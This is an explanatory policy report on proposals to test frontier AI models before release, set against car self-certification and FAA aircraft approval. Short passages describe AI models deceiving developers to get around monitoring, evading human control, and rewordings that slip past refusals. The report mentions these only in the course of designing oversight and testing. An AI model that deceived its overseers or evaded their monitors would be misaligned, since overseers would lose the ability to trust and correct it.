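# Regulating Frontier AI Like Cars and Aircraft: Safety Testing Before Release for Cyber, Biological and Child-Safety Risks

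## How cars and aircraft are approved, and what would be tested in an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind that powers ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, members of Congress and campaign groups proposed that such models pass safety tests before release. The proposals deal mainly with the risks that a model could help someone break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or harm children.

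Supporters usually explain the idea by comparing AI to older machines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in June 2026 that the best analogy is "to cars, airplanes, or drugs". He proposed an AI regulator patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that approves aircraft. The regulator would have the power to block or reverse a model's release.

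An American carmaker needs no government approval before it sells a new model, but an aircraft maker needs several approvals, which take years for a new type. Anyone who wants to regulate AI "like cars and airplanes" therefore has to choose between the two systems.

### Cars: the maker vouches for the product

American car-safety law goes back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which lets the government set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. Every standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. The first standards appeared in February 1967, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes and enforces them.

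Car manufacturers in the United States self-certify, which means they declare that each vehicle meets every applicable standard and label it to say so. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) explains that the country does not require type approval for vehicles, meaning official approval of a design before anyone may sell products built to it. The act requires "reasonable care" in making the declaration but does not specify a method. SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts, advises that a declaration can rest on engineering analysis or computer simulation, without a crash test. NHTSA (2020) likewise holds that the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own compliance tests.

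The government acts mostly after cars go on sale. NHTSA buys some cars on the market and tests them. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect, or a failure to meet a standard, must tell the agency within five working days, notify owners and dealers, and fix the fault, usually free of charge. NHTSA can also identify a defect or failure itself and order a recall. To help the agency spot problems early, manufacturers above a certain size (5,000 vehicles a year for most categories) send it quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. All manufacturers must keep records of possible safety malfunctions for five years.

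Separately, NHTSA crash-tests new cars under its New Car Assessment Program and awards them up to five stars, which makers must show on a label. A car with a poor rating may still go on sale, so the programme relies on buyers to favour safer cars.

In the European Union, a manufacturer must obtain type-approval from a national authority before it sells a new model. The authority, or a laboratory it has designated, runs or witnesses tests on representative vehicles and reviews how the manufacturer will keep later production consistent with them. Approval in one country is valid across the Union, and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with each car. Regulating AI "like cars" could therefore mean following either the EU or the US approach.

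### One crash test

What "objective terms" means is easiest to see in a single test. *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers what happens to the people inside a car when it hits something. In the belted frontal test for newer cars, the car travels straight into a fixed rigid barrier at any speed up to and including 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). A dummy with the build of an average man sits in the driver's seat and another in the front passenger's seat. Instruments record for 300 milliseconds after the impact. No part of the dummy may leave the passenger compartment, and the readings must stay within these limits:

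| Part of the dummy | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Head injury criterion (HIC), over at most 15 milliseconds | 700 |
| Chest | Acceleration | 60 g, except for peaks totalling 3 milliseconds |
| Chest | Compression of the breastbone towards the spine | 63 mm |
| Thigh | Force along each upper leg | 2,250 pounds |
| Neck | Index combining force along the neck with bending | 1 |

The head figure needs a word of explanation. Take any stretch of the crash up to 15 milliseconds long and average the head's acceleration over it, in multiples of gravity. Raise that average to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds:

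HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

The score comes from the worst stretch of time. A head that slowed at a steady 74 g for the full 15 milliseconds would score about 700. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by more than five, so the score rises much faster with acceleration than with duration. The neck index divides the force along the neck and the bending moment by their respective critical values, then adds the two results. A pull of 6,806 newtons would reach the limit on its own.

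The standard's drafters closed off several ways a car could pass without being safe. The limits apply at every speed up to the maximum, so a manufacturer cannot tune the car for one speed. A companion test uses unbelted dummies at 20 to 25 miles an hour and at angles of up to 30 degrees. If a car's sensors can tell a person from a dummy and would therefore hold back the air bag in a test, the manufacturer must give NHTSA a way to bypass them.

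A pass covers only the crashes and bodies that the test represents. For years the frontal test relied on a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that did well in that test seriously injured some smaller people on the road. NHTSA changed the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) to reduce those injuries, "particularly for small women and young children".

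### Aircraft: approval comes first

The FAA issues three kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the factory that will build copies of it. An airworthiness certificate allows an individual aircraft to fly. GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook chapter on certification, notes that a type certificate alone does not permit an aircraft to fly.

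The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft approval into seven phases. The maker first briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies. They then agree on the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. If the design has novel features, the FAA can add special conditions for it. Next, the maker drafts a plan for showing compliance with each regulation through tests, analysis, inspections or simulations, and the agency decides what it will accept as proof. These steps all come before the main testing. While the maker builds, the FAA audits its factory and quality system. In the test phase, inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, and the agency authorises and oversees flight tests. The FAA then issues the type certificate and, after that, the production certificate.

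Once a company holds a production certificate, it can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Major design changes need separate approval. The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years. It also says it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, although it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' staff. That practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

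The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current rule for the systems of large airliners, requires that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. A catastrophic failure is one that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. The rule gives no figure, but in the accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. This limit applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately, not to the airplane as a whole. The limits are looser for less severe failures: about one in ten million per flight hour for those that might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that would significantly increase the crew's workload.

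The limit of one failure per billion flight hours came from a rough calculation British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which left one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had no more than a hundred ways of failing catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it and to the rest of the guidance have had an acceptable record in service.

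Engineers can't test an aircraft to that standard directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so they calculate the probability of failure instead. Suppose two systems each fail with a probability of one in 100,000 in any given hour, and the airplane would crash only if both failed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. That calculation does not hold if a fire or a shared design error can disable both at once, so the FAA's guidance describes separate analyses for such common causes. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough where experience indicates that the failure can happen.

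Aviation regulators already have some practice in approving things they cannot fully test, and the same guidance covers two such cases. The first is systems that are too complex to test in every state. For these, the applicant may use "development assurance", a disciplined record of how engineers specified, built and checked the system. The second is emergency evacuation equipment. The FAA could not define scenarios to calculate from because so many things can lead to an evacuation. It therefore exempts this equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

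In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates civil aviation accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. The FAA then decides whether to alter its rules.

### What both systems depend on

Car and aircraft regulation depend on the same five conditions. The product has a defined use, such as carrying people along roads or between airports. Engineers know most of the ways it can fail. A second laboratory can repeat the test and get much the same result. Regulators set the pass mark in advance, such as a maximum head injury score of 700 in a car crash test, or a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would destroy the airplane. Decades of accident records show whether products that pass are safe in use.

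Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* gives a similar but shorter list of what a reliable test needs: a precise definition of what it measures, a standard way of running it, and results that people can interpret. Microsoft develops AI models and so has an interest in the outcome. It gathered experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The experts also observed that strict testing before release often followed well-documented failures and rests on decades of technical standards.

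### How an AI model reaches the public

An AI model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Nobody programs the model's abilities directly, so the developer has to test it to find out what it can do. Laws often identify the largest models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

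The next step is capability evaluation. To test for cyber risk, an evaluator might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it finds and exploits it. To test for biological risk, the evaluator might give it laboratory problems to solve. A more demanding study measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. It usually compares two groups, only one of which has the model. The results of all these tests depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance through better instructions, more time or extra software. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Crash tests do not have this problem, because a car's behavior in a collision does not depend on instructions.

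The developer then adds safeguards to prevent misuse of the model's capabilities. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and monitor for abuse. Testers also try to defeat these safeguards. The risk that remains is called residual risk. A test before release could therefore examine either the model's capabilities or its safeguards, and a model with dangerous capabilities might still pass a test of its safeguards.

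Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out their own rules for testing models and for responding when a model reaches a risk threshold. With a new model, they also publish a system card, which reports its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Independent organisations, called third-party evaluators, sometimes examine the model too, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The company's own staff may use the model during the weeks of testing or well before then, which is called internal deployment.

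Developers release AI models in one of two ways. Usually the weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can then change the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model for everyone at once, which is faster than any car recall. The other way is to release an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Users can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

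*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) identifies three points at which a regulator could require approval: before training, before the release of weights, and before access through an API. The type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, is the aircraft certificate that carries over most naturally to AI, since a model's weights are in effect its design. A production certificate would be much less useful, because copies of a file do not vary as copies of an airplane can.

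### The five conditions applied to AI

| Condition | Frontier AI models | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | One model writes software, tutors children and answers laboratory questions | In dispute |
| Known ways of failing | Some harms have names and tests; others may be unknown | Partly met, extent in dispute |
| Repeatable test | Evaluators can put the same questions to identical copies | Met easily, but the meaning of a score is in dispute |
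| Pass mark | No agreed level of acceptable risk | In dispute |
| Record of accidents | Short, and thinnest for the gravest harms | In dispute |

AI models are easier to test repeatedly than cars. A laboratory that has crashed a car must buy another, while an evaluator can ask a model ten thousand questions overnight and ask them again the next day. But small changes in wording can change a model's answers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite an experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor rewording that preserved meaning shifted leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. This is a strong objection to certifying a model on one fixed list of questions, but a weaker one to a test that samples many wordings and reports a failure rate, which is close to what Levy and Perl recommend. Under their scheme,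 a public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers, and a statistical method then puts an upper bound on the model's actual failure rate.

However, they demonstrate the scheme on an automatic braking system, and it leaves out deliberate attacks. Aviation's probability calculations leave them out too, because they treat failures as random events. That assumption looks doubtful for cyber and biological misuse. If one wording in a thousand gets past a model's refusals, an ordinary user will rarely stumble on it, but someone who wants a weapon can keep trying until they find it.

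Developers deliberately build these models without a defined use, because their generality makes them valuable. Experts on gene editing and nanotechnology in the Microsoft study had similarly found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract, and easier once they knew the particular application. One way around this is to test for named hazards instead of uses. An examiner would test whether the model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, for example, rather than whether it is safe in general. A pass would cover only the hazards that somebody thought to name.

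There is little agreement on what the pass mark should be. Levy and Perl compared the rules of the EU, China and the United States and found that none puts a number on acceptable risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that AI has "no common measuring stick" for when a model becomes dangerous. It proposes hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, similar to the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would publish them within six months. Such a scale would not need a probability. Those who prefer a numerical limit can fairly point out that aviation's one-in-a-billion figure also began as a rough estimate, but the British regulators at least had an accident rate to base it on.

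AI has no such rate for the worst harms, and people disagree about whether to wait for one. Mark and Scher observe that governments have historically adapted to new technology after a catastrophe, and they trace the FAA to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that with sufficiently capable AI, such a response may come too late. However, NHTSA could correct its crash test because it had real injuries to compare with the dummy's readings, and an AI regulator acting before the first disaster would have to set the pass mark without that kind of evidence.

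## The case for a government power to block unsafe models

Three years before the 2026 debate, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out much of the reasoning for approving AI models before release. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought frontier models might need their own rules because a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected or noticed, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people have access, and models can spread quickly beyond their original safeguards.

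"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed that governments help set safety standards, keep track of what developers were building, and enforce the standards. Governments could give an authority the power to penalise developers, or require a licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one. The paper acknowledged that models on the market in 2023 did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, and that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law.

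Others soon called for governments to adopt this option. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, recommended licensing the most advanced systems. Developers would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit its release. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a detailed scheme for what it called approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The scheme drew mainly on the FAA's type certificate for aircraft.

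### Why Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic held back from asking for binding safety rules in those years. Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The company already expected that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself act dangerously, but it did not know what form the danger would take, how best to test for it or what would reduce it. He argued that a law written then could easily have imposed pointless work on companies and missed the main risks.

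Amodei's evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He says that when the company sets requirements for future models in advance, 95 percent of the compliance effort is likely to go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be covered. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, for the same reason. Anthropic instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. He hoped the disclosures would show which risks were real, so that legislators could target them in later rules.

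Amodei believes the time has come for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. His main reason is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. He regards it as proof that AI models now have "global and national strategic consequence". He thinks biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not long after.

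This argument is stronger for cyber risk than for the other risks. Amodei's condition for binding rules was that a risk had taken a definite shape, and by his own account only cyber risk clearly has. For biological weapons and loss of control, he is asking legislators to do something close to what he thought unwise in 2024. His reply is that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI goes from "an amusing toy" to something far more powerful. On that view, legislators who wait for each risk to become clear will always act too late.

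Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs because a modern economy depends on all three, yet they can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He means the comparison only for the present stage. He thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need harsher rules. He gives severe biological risk as an example, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders.

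### What Anthropic's framework contains

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released at the same time as the essay, turns the essay's outline into proposed legal obligations. The rules would cover companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and have no obligations under the rules. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

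The obligations concern four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the automation of research and development. Automated research is on the list because AI that speeds up AI development could make the other three worse.

Each developer would have to test its models for all four and publish a summary of the results. It would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and issue a system card with each release that is materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones. At least every six months, it would have to publish a risk report on all its models, estimating the danger that remains after safeguards. The report would include models that only the company's staff use if those are substantially riskier than the ones on sale.

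Developers would report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days. These incidents include theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Security rules would require developers to protect their weights against outsiders and insiders, and to regularly attack their own defences to find weaknesses.

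Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of such evaluators does not yet exist. It also expects some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

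The framework is less definite about stopping a model. Anthropic firmly recommends penalties for lying, for skipping required tests and for failing to report, with fines that scale with worldwide revenue. It also recommends protection for whistleblowers. The authority to "block or deter" a release appears separately, as a set of options, and Anthropic says governments could begin with a lighter approach. In the version it sketches, the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

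- The developer did not complete and publish its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards in place.

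The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. One is to require it to sue for any remedy, except when a catastrophe is imminent. It could then act first, but would have to reverse the measure if a court did not uphold it in time. Another is to let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever made them, and developers could challenge its remedies in court through a fast procedure.

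### How close this comes to aircraft approval

The framework provides for regular outside evaluations but does not require one before each launch. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, tests it, publishes a system card and puts the model on sale the same day. In May, after the public has had the model for two months, the company's outside evaluator finds that it gives real help to people building a biological weapon and that users can get past the safeguards. The agency now has grounds to go to court, and the court orders the company to restrict the model and hold back the next one.

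An aircraft maker in the same position would still have been waiting for its type certificate. Anthropic's system is closer to the American rules for cars, in which the maker vouches for the product and the government has to find any faults afterwards. The only certification is the developer's yearly declaration that it has followed its own safety framework, though Anthropic adds an outside reviewer, which carmakers do not need. In his essay, Amodei goes further than his company's system and would have the government block any model that falls short in testing.

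A good defence of the weaker design is that certifying every model requires a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one. Most of the violations Anthropic lists avoid this problem, because an official can check whether a report exists or whether an evaluator had access without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Only a finding of "significant risk" requires that decision, which Anthropic leaves to the developer and the evaluator.

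Under this arrangement, the agency may be unable to act when it disagrees with the evaluators. If an evaluator cleared a model that government scientists with classified information thought dangerous, an agency under Anthropic's strictest limit could do nothing about the model unless it found fault with the evaluation itself. Disclosure laws alone are still weaker, because a company could publish a finding that its model was a catastrophic risk and keep selling the model without violating them.

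Child safety falls outside the framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page that summarises the proposal and shares its title with Amodei's essay, lists child safety among the matters that states should remain free to regulate. Some supporters of vetting before release, however, want children protected. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and 60 others signed a letter asking President Trump to have the government vet potentially dangerous AI systems. The letter, from Humans First, listed children, workers and national security as being at risk. It shows that support for vetting extends to the populist right, but a regulator limited to Anthropic's four risks could not act on the risk to children.

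### Proposals that go further

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that every frontier model should have to pass a review before its public release. The reviewer could be CAISI (the government's testing centre) or private auditors that the government licenses and AI companies pay. Sexton thinks CAISI's budget of $15 million is far too small for either arrangement and wants at least $100 million a year.

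Sexton's best argument is that the US government already blocks models, and does so without clear rules. In June 2026 it used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton notes that it treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though he considers that model similarly capable. For him, the question is whether this power should have written rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise complains in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration holds back releases on "unspecified criteria". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune that "without rules, businesses can't plan", as reported in The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026).

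This is a serious answer to people who fear that officials would abuse a power to block models, because officials can abuse the present arrangement more easily. But a new law would leave the government's export-control powers in place unless Congress also restricted them, and Sexton does not explain how the new process would stop a president from using them.

Under Sexton's proposal, decisions to block a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and intelligence agencies would contribute what they know. The review would consider only whether the model is safe to release, and Sexton admits that the answer is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". His regulator would therefore have to exercise the kind of judgement that Anthropic's limits are designed to prevent. The memo also wrongly cites cars as a precedent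 for products that the United States vets before they reach the public, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

ARI focuses on a different weakness: developers write the safety frameworks they are later judged by, so a developer could comply by promising little. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would set minimum standards for every framework, and later revisions could not reduce the public's margin of safety. Developers would contribute expertise, but "input is different from authorship". Anthropic's framework sets no such minimum standards and relies on outside evaluators and public criticism to expose weak promises.

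The government would also do the checking at first. Federal teams would test the models, and a standing group of examiners, patterned on how the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices. Private verifiers could take over some of this work if enough competent ones appeared, but the government would always decide for itself whether a developer's framework was adequate. The rules would apply to models used inside a company as well as those on sale. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research.

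ARI wants each developer's framework to state in advance the conditions under which it must stop developing or deploying a model. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, senior officials could issue an emergency order to halt training, internal use or release, or to recall a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. This requirement would protect companies from hasty orders, but the government could find it hard to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which partly addresses Amodei's worry about rules that outlive their usefulness.

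The newest and most restrictive proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Although it is called an act, it is a campaign group's draft, and the institute names no sponsor in Congress. The ban goes further than the aviation comparison and is nearer to the nuclear one that Amodei keeps in reserve.

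Smith makes the general case with everyday comparisons. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the BBC in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), and he made the same point about cartons of milk. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, lists the three measures he discussed: AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices should have an emergency brake, companies should report incidents and tell the victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and government evaluators should sign off on AI before release. He called the last measure the most important and compared it to the certification of passenger aircraft.

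Smith is right that ordinary goods face legal checks that AI does not, but his comparison is less helpful on what an AI inspector should look for. A milk inspector tests for known contaminants against set limits, and Smith offered no equivalent for a frontier model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Risks covered | Examiner | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Independent evaluator; possibly a government agency later | Options for fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models in use, after a listed violation |
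| Third Way (Sexton), August 2026 | Release of a frontier model, defined by training scale and capability; no figure | Catastrophic harm, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks | CAISI or licensed private auditors | No release if the model fails review |
| ARI, August 2026 | At least 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in yearly training costs | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyber operations; automated research; manipulation; autonomy | Government first, private verifiers later | Penalties, and emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
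| Future of Life Institute, December 2026 | Use or deployment; its summary gives no size threshold | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human control | Independent testers | No use or deployment before testing; a ban on the most dangerous systems |
| Brad Smith, October 2026 | Release of a frontier model | No list | Government evaluators | Sign-off before release |

### Whether large companies would gain

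Anthropic and Microsoft would both have to follow the rules they propose, and critics suspect the companies would profit from those rules. Reuters reported that some people think executives who call for slower AI development want rules that preserve their companies' lead. A company with thousands of staff can pay for evaluators, reports and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can.

The proposals answer this mainly by exempting small companies. Anthropic's financial thresholds would leave out most start-ups, and ARI wants to cover only "a handful of well-resourced" developers. Sexton requires that compliance not be so onerous that it deters responsible competition, but he does not say how to ensure that. Anthropic's equal-treatment clause addresses a different danger, that officials might favour one large company over another.

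Third Way, ARI and the Future of Life Institute do not sell frontier models, yet they ask for at least as much as Anthropic does. The large developers also disagree with one another. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have proposed plans that begin more gently than Anthropic's. None of this rules out self-interest on Anthropic's part. The points that most deserve a sceptic's scrutiny are those where independent groups want stricter rules than the company does, and the clearest is ARI's demand that the government set the minimum standards.

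The exemptions reduce safety. As training becomes more efficient, a small company will be able to build a model as capable as today's largest, and under Anthropic's financial thresholds it could release that model without any of these checks. Both Anthropic and ARI would eventually address this by defining covered models according to what they can do. But a regulator can apply such a definition only to models that someone has already tested, so small developers would have to pay for at least some testing to show that they were exempt.

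## The case for starting with voluntary tests and an industry-funded examiner

A government that blocks unsafe models needs a test that can identify them, and nobody has yet produced one that developers and regulators all accept. Some people therefore want developers to submit their models voluntarily at first, with passing made compulsory only after examiners have learned which tests work. The two main plans for this come from the head of Google DeepMind and from OpenAI, and the examiner would test both companies' models.

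The lightest version needs no new law. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, *Kicking the Tires* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, questioned what legal authority the president had to make developers take part and suggested a voluntary system instead. Developers could give CAISI, the government's testing centre, early access to any model with materially new capabilities. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could then pay to help public bodies and companies protect their systems. By taking part, developers would avoid a backlash for knowingly releasing a model that threatened critical systems, and might prevent stricter rules.

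This suits cyber risk, because defenders can patch some flaws within a few weeks of a warning. It would be less useful against a model that helps people make a pathogen, since no country can develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He argued that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it because of a commercial and geopolitical race. He proposed a US standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test the most powerful models before release.

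The body would choose which models to examine by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were open, and all other models would be exempt. Unlike Anthropic's financial thresholds, this rule would cover a small company with a very capable model. Few companies would hide high scores to avoid a review, because they like to advertise them.

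At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and replace any that had become too easy. Developers would help with the early tests, but the body would later write its own "held-out" tests, with questions that developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to answer.

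Once the protocol is "shown to be effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the United States. The plan would then be stricter than Anthropic's framework, which requires no outside review before release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger warranted it.

Thirty days is much shorter than the years it takes to certify a new aircraft type. But a frontier model often has a successor within months, so a review that took years would usually end after the model was obsolete. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the body running "before year-end" and called the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call".

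### How FINRA works, and what carries over

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. It gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's stock-market regulator, which in effect delegates the oversight of brokers to it (Claims Journal, 2026).

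The SEC's role is hard to copy because no other federal agency has a clear legal mandate to hand regulatory powers to an industry body and supervise how it uses them, according to *A FINRA for AI?*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026). That probably explains why the version the White House considered in July would, oddly, have put AI testing under the SEC.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
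| Funding | The firms it regulates | Mostly the AI industry |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, not named |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the United States |
| Board | More public members than industry members | A majority of independent members |
| Subject of examination | How firms behave, against written rules | What models can do, using tests still to be developed |

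An AI body could easily copy FINRA's funding model and board structure, but not its work. FINRA's inspectors mostly check conduct against existing rules, while an AI body would have to invent its tests and judge a product before the public has used it.

The examiner would also handle far more dangerous information than FINRA does. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, note that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. A body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They recommend three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

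FINRA's record with brokers is also mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. If FINRA was this reluctant to put a warning label on a brokerage, an AI body might well hesitate to hold back the main product of a company that funds it.

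### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would keep the examiner inside the government, at CAISI. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The evaluation would cover a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains.

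CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI justifies this partly by saying that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not a "single institutional gatekeeper". It would add yearly outside audits and regular assessments by CAISI-certified evaluators. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

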